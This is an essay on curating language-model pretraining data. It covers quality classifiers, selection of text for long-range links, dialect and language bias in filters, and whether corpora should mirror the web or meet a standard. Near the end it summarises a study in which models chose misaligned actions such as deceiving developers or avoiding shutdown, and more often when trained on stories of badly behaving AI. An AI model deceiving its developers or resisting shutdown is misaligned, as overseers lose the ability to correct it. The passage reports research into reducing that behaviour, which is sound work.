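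This happens because an ideal classifier ranks each document by how much more common its kind is in the reference set than in the crawl. Suppose the reference set is 60 percent essays and 40 percent worked solutions, while the crawl is 20 percent essays, 1 percent worked solutions and 79 percent other pages. Essays are three times as common in the reference set as in the crawl, and worked solutions are forty times as common. A filter that keeps the top 21 percent of the crawl includes both, but one that keeps the top 1 percent includes only worked solutions, even though most of the reference set is essays.

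The formula behind Theorem 3 gives a perfectly trained model's loss on the reference text as the entropy of that text plus its divergence from the training corpus. If we count only the kind of document, the divergence in this example is 3.1 bits for the whole crawl and 0.8 bits for the top 21 percent. For the top 1 percent it is infinite, because no essays are left. Real networks never reach an infinite loss, but their loss also falls and then rises as the filter gets stricter.

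Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern inside the reference sets too. They sorted one set by classifier score and found that stricter filtering kept improving how well the model predicted the top tenth, but sharply worsened how well it predicted the bottom tenth. The top tenth also resembled the benchmark questions more closely, which explains why accuracy rose. A higher benchmark score after filtering is therefore not evidence that a model has learned more of the structure of good writing. A long-form genre that is common both in the reference set and on the web gets only a middle score, so a strict cutoff may remove it.

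In a further experiment in the same paper, models trained on mixtures with less shuffling mostly did better than models trained on mixtures with more, even when tested on the more heavily shuffled mixture. This seems to conflict with Mohri and colleagues' result, but here the shuffled documents replaced intact ones, whereas Mohri and colleagues kept all the intact documents and added shuffled ones. Replacement also causes the harm in Riis's loop. The two experiments also used different amounts of training, and Nait Saada and colleagues' projections suggest that the benefit of cleaner text shrinks as models train on more tokens.

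### Selecting for distant links

Some developers of long-context models select text directly for links between distant passages. *Long Context is Not Long at All* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProLong, which divides a document of about 32,000 tokens into 256 segments. For a pair of segments, a small language model predicts the later one with and without the earlier one in its context. The pair's score rises with the relative drop in perplexity when the earlier segment is included and with the distance between the segments.

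Repetition would distort such a score, because each copy of a passage makes the next copy easy to predict. ProLong therefore lowers the score when all the earlier segments help about equally. A document that repeats one passage from start to finish scores close to zero, although it can have a large depth gap.

Chen and colleagues used the score to choose half of a collection of books and code, and trained Llama 2 models on that half. In a test where the model had to find one entry in a list of 300, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.0 percent, compared with 52.6 percent after training on a random half and 59.5 percent after training on the whole collection. The 13-billion-parameter model gained only 1.9 points over the random half and did no better than with the whole collection. On questions about a set of 20 documents, the smaller model gained 1.4 points over the random half and the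 larger one gained 0.7.

LongFilter, from Deng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Length*, is closer to Riis's measure. A language model predicts each token twice, once with a long context and once with only the nearby text. If these predictions give the actual token probabilities p_long and p_short, the document's score is the average over its tokens of

p_long × log₂(p_long / p_short)

The average over a whole corpus would equal the depth gap per token for a learner limited to the short context if it omitted the first factor and used the corpus's true probabilities instead of a model's estimates. In the 0011 text, an order-2 model gives each digit a probability of 1/2 and a longer context raises this to 1, so both measures equal 1 bit per digit.

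The first factor makes a large difference for weaker links. If a remark fifty pages back raises the probability of a word from 0.1 to 1 percent, that word adds 3.3 bits to the sum behind the depth gap but only 0.03 to LongFilter's. If the remark raises the probability from 1 to 90 percent, the contributions are 6.5 and 5.8. The score therefore favours links that make the next word almost certain, such as a name the text has already given, over hints that make a word more likely but still improbable. It also misses any link that the scoring model cannot use.

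Deng and colleagues report that nearly all of the text in many long documents can be predicted from local context. When they extended Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, training on the documents that LongFilter selected improved the model's performance on three sets of long-context tests.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, compared such methods under equal conditions. They extended the context window of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to 128,000 tokens, using training text that each method chose from the same 3 million long documents. Their own method counts key tokens, an idea from earlier work on measuring perplexity. A token is a key token if its probability given the long context is at least 13.5 percent and at least 7.4 times its probability given only the last 4,096 tokens. They kept documents in which more than 5 percent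 of the tokens were key tokens. When they scored the full 128,000 tokens, only 1.7 percent of the documents qualified.

The table gives average scores over three training runs on two sets of long-context tests.

| Selection of long documents | HELMET | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.05 | 78.03 |
| ProLong, adapted | 51.98 | 78.41 |
| LongFilter | 53.37 | 79.68 |
| Share of key tokens | 55.59 | 81.31 |

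RULER is the fairer test of the last row, because Jia and colleagues had used HELMET to choose the 5 percent threshold. Random choice did at least as well as selection by perplexity, by compressibility, or by a language model's judgment of whether later passages depended on earlier ones. Random long documents scored about 3 points higher at the full length than sequences that could consist of several joined documents. Joined documents have no links across their boundaries, like the joined three-digit blocks in the earlier example.

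*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filtering long scientific documents by how much gzip could compress them. According to Jia and colleagues, the Olmo team had also tried key-token filters and saw no clear advantage. One of those filters removed the top and bottom fifths of documents, as is usual for compressibility, where both extremes are suspect. When Jia and colleagues copied that rule, it did worse than random selection. For distant links, the top-ranked documents help most.

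Training on selected documents made the model better at finding information far back in a text, but not reliably better at using it. At 128,000 tokens, the model scored 83.5 on HELMET's recall tasks, compared with 62.8 for the model trained on randomly selected documents. On HELMET's questions about long documents, the two models differed by at most 1.1 points at any length. Tasks that required combining many scattered items, or following a variable through a chain of assignments, showed no consistent gain. The selection scores may partly cause this difference between tasks, since they favour words that an earlier passage almost determines.

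The advantage over random long documents also held for two larger models, with context windows of 256,000 tokens and a training mixture that was two thirds short text. RULER scores rose by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.3 for OLMo 3-7B, while results on short tasks hardly changed. These experiments are the best evidence so far that selecting text can increase a learner's depth. However, they cover only one round of training on existing documents, and none of the models trained on selected text wrote the training text for a successor.

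Fully scoring the 3 million documents would take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours on a graphics processor. Scoring only the first half of the 128,000-token span took less than half the time per document and led to nearly the same test results. Even so, developers would be unlikely to score a whole crawl this way.

### Finished work and failed attempts

A corpus full of distant links can still lack something a learner needs. For example, a journal prints a proof but not the approaches that failed. Riis therefore warns that filtering can help learners imitate results but harm those who need to search.

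Theorem 3 makes the concern more precise. Suppose a proof takes five choices, each between two moves that look equally promising, and a wrong move leads to an obvious dead end. Published proofs contain only the right moves. A learner that cannot tell the moves apart in advance has to guess, and on average it gets all five right once in 32 attempts. If a checker judges only complete attempts, the learner writes an average of 160 moves per valid proof. Published proofs also never show the position after a wrong move, so training on them gives the learner no probabilities for its next move there.

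Now suppose the corpus consists of working notes, in which people try one of two moves and, if it fails, go back and take the other. A learner trained on the notes still guesses, but it also learns to go back. Half of its choices take one step and half take three, so a proof takes ten steps on average.

Finished proofs are the better training text if the learner is good enough to recognise the right move. It needs five steps after training on them, but still takes ten after training on the notes, because it learns to make each move as often as the note-takers did, including the mistakes. Developers could avoid this by leaving the wrong moves in the context without training the model to predict them. So failed attempts are most useful where success is hard to foresee, mainly because they show how to notice an error and recover from it.

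Riis argues for the distinction but doesn't test it by training one learner on results and another on records of the search. The Python experiment by Amin and colleagues offers indirect evidence. Training on accepted programs made the model more reliable but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve, and training without the filter shrank that range. The unfiltered programs included many failures but no indication of where they went wrong or how to repair them, so accepting everything does not preserve the skill of searching.

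Some records of trial and error are public. Forum threads contain broken code along with the replies that fix it, and version histories show which changes programmers later reversed. A quality filter that prefers polished explanations could remove many of these pages, even though they link errors to their corrections.

Where an automatic check exists, developers can also easily produce new failures by letting a model attempt problems and recording what the checker rejects. Losing the public record of failed attempts therefore matters less there than in fields such as laboratory science, where repeating a failed experiment can take months and the only account of it may be in someone's notebook.

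## Should a corpus mirror public text or meet a standard?

Whether failed proofs and broken code belong in a corpus depends on what the corpus is for. One view is that it should mirror the language people use, mistakes included, and the other is that developers should choose text that meets a standard. Rogers (2021) set out the arguments on both sides in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, during a heated dispute among language researchers over how carefully developers should select training text.

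### The case for a mirror

Rogers describes and agrees with Yoav Goldberg's argument that for some purposes a model should reflect "how the language is actually being used". A social scientist studying online racism needs the racist comments, and a corpus without them would give a false picture. Goldberg and Jacob Buckman also suggested that developers could keep hateful text in the corpus, so that a model learns to recognise it, and then block such text in the model's output.

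Another argument for mirroring is that filters impose their makers' taste. To filter the web for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Each article's score is the estimated probability that it is high quality. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than opinion pieces about food.

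Scores also depended on where the school was. A newspaper's average score was about 1 point higher where local homes were worth twice as much, where the share of college graduates was 17 points higher, or where the county's urban share was 14 points higher. These small effects add up. Between two schools of the same size and type, the regression predicts a score about 10 points lower for the one whose county is 80 percent rural instead of 10, whose area has 15 percent college graduates instead of 60, and whose local homes are worth an eighth as much. All the factors together explain only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

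The score also did not track other kinds of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For 12,100 English exam essays, the exam question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than amateur fan fiction.

Filters can also treat a dialect as bad writing. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. A classifier labelled at most 0.18 percent of the documents in any corpus as African American Language. By their counts, the list of blocked words used to build C4 removed about 8 percent of all documents, but 37 percent of those with this label. Of the 16 automatic filters they tested on web pages, 13 gave lower average scores to African American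 Language than to the mainstream English of white Americans. The counts are rough, because human annotators found no features of the variety in more than half of the texts they checked. Many of those were lists of search terms and artists' names.

Language identification can remove some languages from a corpus before any filter judges quality. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked speakers of 109 languages to label web text and used the labels to test eight language identification programs. None did well on every kind of text, and older tests had overestimated their accuracy on web pages for many languages. For many smaller languages, the programs' training data was mostly religious text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing programs to find the pages, so their test leaves out text that those programs miss and may still be too easy. *Reflections and New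 Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says standard pipelines remove minority dialects and low-resource languages partly because language identification is unreliable and partly because perplexity filters often rely on a model fitted to a small corpus.

The speakers of these varieties may then get worse answers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted questions that models had answered correctly in standard English into other varieties. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 7 to 20 points for Singaporean and African American English. Any rewording would probably cause some of this drop, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses. The study does not trace the drop to filtering.

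### The case for a standard

One argument for a standard is that a web crawl is not a neutral sample of language. One of Rogers's reviewers argued that training sets are now so large that they are "the entire data universe". Rogers replied that people have unequal access to technology and unequal means to defend their privacy and copyright, and that platforms such as Facebook keep much of their text out of reach. Collecting more pages from the same sources doesn't correct this. Gururangan and colleagues report that 1 percent of the sites supplied 75 percent of the documents in an open copy of the Reddit-based corpus behind GPT-2.

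Every crawl also depends on its makers' choices. FineWeb, for example, blocked adult sites and accepted a page as English if a classifier scored it at least 0.65. About 40 percent of documents passed, and *FineWeb2* (2025) built its multilingual corpus from the other 60 percent. An English page in an unusual dialect that scored 0.6 would therefore have gone into the multilingual pool.

An unfiltered crawl can also misrepresent the people whose language it is supposed to mirror. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of corpora for Lombard, a language of northern Italy, found that the web-based ones were almost entirely noise, boilerplate and text in other languages. Deas and colleagues' annotators examined C4 texts with features of African American Language and judged that 51 percent were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some were advertisements in which companies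 imitated the variety.

A corpus that accurately mirrors public text may still be poor training data. Rogers points out that most questions people ask in daily life are about things like the time and the weather, so a question-answering system trained on them in natural proportions would learn little else. Some rules of grammar are also rare in ordinary text, such as the rule that makes "What did you meet the man who bought?" ungrammatical. Rogers cites a study in which the language model RoBERTa learned irregular verbs from fewer than 10 million tokens but still did poorly on such rules after 30 billion.

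In some experiments, strict filtering also produces better models. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered German corpus gave better results than one pass over a larger, less filtered one. A difference in repetition may explain why Mohri and colleagues' larger models instead did best on unfiltered text. Those models could train repeatedly on unfiltered text too, whereas the German comparison repeated only the filtered text.

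The spread of model-written text strengthens the case for a standard. Rogers noted in 2021 that GPT-3 was already generating 4.5 billion words a day, and that synthetic text would affect future models if it entered their training data. A corpus that mirrors today's web includes text that earlier models wrote, and that text lacks any long-range links those models failed to reproduce.

But mirroring the web is different from mirroring the people who use a language. The linguists who built the British National Corpus wanted a faithful picture of British English. They planned which kinds of speech and writing to include, documented the speakers and negotiated with publishers. Their plan was a standard in Riis's sense because it did not depend on the current statistics of any corpus, just as the normative agents in Riis's simulation published from a fixed target. Riis's result about lost depth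 therefore does not count against mirroring human language. It does mean that mirroring human language today requires a rule about model-written text, since copying the web's proportions would include it.

### Normative does not mean moral

A unit test is normative in Riis's sense because it checks a program against a fixed requirement, but it is not a moral test, since a program that steals passwords can pass it. A moral filter may also do nothing to preserve depth. If a developer removes every page that contains a certain slur, an n-gram model can learn that rule completely, as it can the earlier ban on the pair 11, so the rule preserves no depth. A rule against stories that end up endorsing cruelty would be different, because applying it requires reading the whole story.

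Developers increasingly use filters to control what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training set, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of this knowledge, which did not let them compare the possible answers. They still lacked most of this knowledge after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner.

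O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on unrelated subjects. In one of their tests, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they read the whole passage. This tests the use of context, though only over short distances. The word list was crude, however. On its own, it removed 9.4 percent of the documents in the final training stage, compared with 5 percent when a classifier reviewed the documents it flagged. The filter also did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

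Filtering may not work for conduct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one such tendency, asking whether a model behaves worse as an AI assistant if its corpus contains many stories and articles about AI systems that behave badly. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's corpus, replacing about 9 percent of the documents. For two other models, they kept that discussion and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in one corpus and badly in the other. The models then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One action was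 always misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers wanted, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any training as assistants.

| Training text | Scenarios with related synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
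| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. Tice and colleagues note that these examples often describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered corpus rarely described such situations at all. After the same assistant training, and when instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

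However, the average score on seven general tests fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. The largest drop was on simple science questions, where the score fell from 85 to 74 percent when the examples were present throughout training. Adding them only near the end avoided most of that loss. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per model, so chance may explain part of the difference. The scenarios are also simple written choices, so they do not show how a model would act over a long task.

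Neither study measured depth beyond standard tests. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, language models wrote all of the nearly 15 million added documents. A corpus can therefore come closer to meeting a moral standard while its share of model-written text grows.

### Several standards at once

One proposed compromise is to use several standards, so that no single one decides which texts are kept. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) predicts several properties of each text because educational value alone is not enough for efficient training. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend applying any single standard more loosely. In their view, filters are most useful for removing bad text at scale, since a tiny selection of the best text lacks variety.

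When developers apply several standards, the way they combine them affects which pages survive. Suppose three filters each accept 60 percent of pages in mainstream English and 40 percent of equally good pages in a dialect, and the filters err independently. If a page must pass all three, 22 percent of the mainstream pages survive but only 6 percent of the dialect pages. A mainstream page is then 3.4 times as likely to survive as a dialect page, compared with 1.5 times under a single filter. If a page needs to pass only one of the three, 94 percent of mainstream pages and 78 percent of dialect pages survive, and the ratio falls to 1.2, but this looser rule also lets in more junk.

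The CuraWeb pipeline uses the stricter kind of rule, removing every document that fails any one of four scores. Real filters also tend to share biases, as 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested did. Adding a fourth filter trained on similar examples gives little protection against the biases of the other three.

### Labels instead of deletion

Deletion is hard to undo, so another proposal is to keep the text and label it. The RedPajama-v2 corpus includes quality scores for each page, and users choose the cutoff. It had the largest share of African American Language in Deas and colleagues' comparison, 0.18 percent, though the margin of error is 0.09 points. One would expect a high share in a collection that deletes little. Developers who keep only the top-scoring pages will lose much of the dialect anyway.

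*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, recommends using labels more carefully. It distinguishes recordings that are hard but valid, such as those with rare terms or mixed languages, from recordings with wrong transcripts. It advises developers to keep the hard ones and weight them suitably in training, correct or remove the wrong ones, and record each change so that they can reverse it. The paper does not test this advice against deletion.

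Labels also help with disagreements over values. Rogers points out that discrimination by skin tone concerns race in the United States but ethnicity, caste and class in India, so a single moral filter would not suit both countries. If developers document what a corpus contains and how they chose it, others can judge whether it suits their purpose.

The most useful label for keeping a learner's depth might be one that marks model-written text, because it would help the learner tell flawed generated stories from human ones. The labels would have to be accurate, and developers would probably still need to remove the poor text for small models.

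### A protected archive and reserved shares

An archive of human text protects against drift and regeneration because later models cannot change it. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which models kept training on their original data and their errors stopped growing, but those experiments did not use an archive selected for depth.

How well an archive works also depends on how developers use it. Suppose copies of an archive of the 0011 text fill a fifth of each new corpus, and order-2 models rewrite the rest. By the earlier formula, the corpus keeps a depth gap of only 0.03 bits. The archive still has a gap of one full bit, which a developer can recover by training on it separately. Mixing the archive into a much larger crawl loses most of that advantage, unless the learner can tell archived text from the rest.

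An archive also lacks whatever its makers left out. Gururangan and colleagues note that institutional archives have favoured the voices of colonisers over those of the colonised. In the Lombard audit, the collections curated by people were far more accurate than the web corpora, but Eastern varieties of Lombard were almost absent from them. An archive also needs new human writing to keep up with the language.

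Reserved shares address a different loss, in which common varieties displace rare ones because they score higher. Sabolčec and colleagues did something similar for languages, keeping the best tenth of the pages in each language and preserving the original proportions between languages, so that no language lost its place to another with higher scores. Their classifier learned to predict the scores that an English classifier gave to translated pages, which might have introduced an English bias. But on a test of cultural knowledge, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the pages it selected scored 61.6 percent, about the same as with a classifier built from multilingual examples (61.4 percent). With a version of the classifier trained only on English pages, the score was 59.3 percent. On a test of regional knowledge, training on the filtered text worked as well as training on text chosen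 without a quality classifier. The 8-billion-parameter models differed only in the last 63 billion tokens of training, after a shared 9.5 trillion, so these small differences are weak evidence about the effects of filtering throughout training.

A reserved share for each language does not protect dialects within it. If a filter scores standard German higher than dialect, the highest-scoring tenth of German pages will contain little dialect. Developers could reserve shares for dialects too, but they would first have to identify dialect text. If they used the classifier from Deas and colleagues' study, much of the share for African American Language would go to other text, such as lists of artists' names. Even within a reserved share, rare words and phrases can disappear by chance if models keep rewriting the text.

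Deas and colleagues therefore want speakers of the variety to help choose the text, and the Lombard audit also recommends community curation. This takes a lot of work. More than eighty people labelled text for CommonLID, and 31 of its 109 languages still had fewer than 100 lines each.
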